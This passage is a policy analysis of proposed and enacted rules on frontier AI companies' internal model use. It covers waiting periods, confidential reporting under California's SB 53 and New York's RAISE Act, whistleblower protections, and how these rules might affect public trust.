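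A rule that counts the waiting period from release may also encourage companies to rush their safeguards. Amodei's proposal counts it from the end of training, so a company can work on safeguards during the waiting period without adding to the delay. Under Patel's, a company that spends 60 days on safeguards must wait 150 days in total, but it could cut that to 110 by finishing them in 20. Patel wants companies to take the time they need, but the rule rewards them for hurrying. Requiring outside testers to approve the safeguards before the 90 days could begin would reduce this problem, although companies would then press the testers to hurry.

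Both waiting periods would be hard to enforce. The public can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its researchers are already using it to design the next one. The end of training may also be hard to date, since Anthropic has said that staff widely used Mythos during the later stages of its development. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check both internal use and when training ended, so the waiting periods probably need them.

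### Would these rules help morale?

Legislators and researchers wrote most of these rules for safety, but they also gave some thought to morale. In the findings of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, legislators wrote that more information about advanced AI would benefit public trust. Yet both laws keep the reports on internal use confidential. There is good reason for this, since publishing them could threaten public safety, according to SB 53, but it limits how much the reports can reassure people.

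A confidential report can still reduce suspicion if people know that a regulator receives it and trust that regulator to act. California could help by publishing how many companies sent their summaries on time and how many it questioned, which would reveal nothing about any model. The law already requires an annual public report on serious incidents, beginning on January 1, 2027, with the details grouped so that nobody can identify a company. If the report lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing happened or nobody reported it, which is also a problem with government registers of AI.

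Whistleblower protection gives companies more reason to disclose because it makes concealment riskier. But SB 53's new protections mainly cover employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks, and the reports they send to the state are exempt from public records requests. An engineer in another department who learns about a dangerous model may still prefer to call a journalist. If staff report a problem through an official channel, officials may fix it before it becomes a scandal. But if the problem becomes public later, people may resent the regulator for having known, as some Americans must have resented the members of Congress who knew about the phone records.

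Patel's rule is the only one here that would do much about unequal access, and it would help only partly. It restricts only the use of a model to build its successors, so a company could still keep a model to itself indefinitely and use it to prove theorems, find software flaws or run its business. The mathematicians who complained that they couldn't use the companies' best models might therefore gain nothing. Patel would also let public versions refuse some kinds of request, so people might resent those limits instead of the delay.

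Loss of control is a better fit for Amodei's proposals. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and a 14-day waiting period would slow it down a little, though few people would notice. Letting the government block internal use might matter more to the public, because elected officials would have a say in what happens inside the companies. This power could also create new suspicion if officials used it in secret, as they have done with the testing framework. Amodei wants a clear procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but thinks disputes over particular decisions are unavoidable.

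Faster public release could make people more worried, at least at first. Patel hopes it would alert the public and governments to what AI can do, but also expects increasingly capable releases to become very unpopular as they threaten jobs. More worry need not mean lower morale, because people who see a powerful model early can complain, organise and vote while they can still influence decisions about it, though some would probably conclude that nobody is in charge.

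It is too soon to know whether the rules have had any of these effects. New York's law isn't in force yet, and California's quarterly summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't count them or judge their quality. The rules also can't reassure people who have never heard of them, so a survey could ask how many Californians know that the state receives these reports. Researchers could then tell one random group that companies send the state these reports, tell a second that the public also gets a summary, and tell a third nothing. If only the second group became more trusting, that would strongly support publishing more of what regulators receive.
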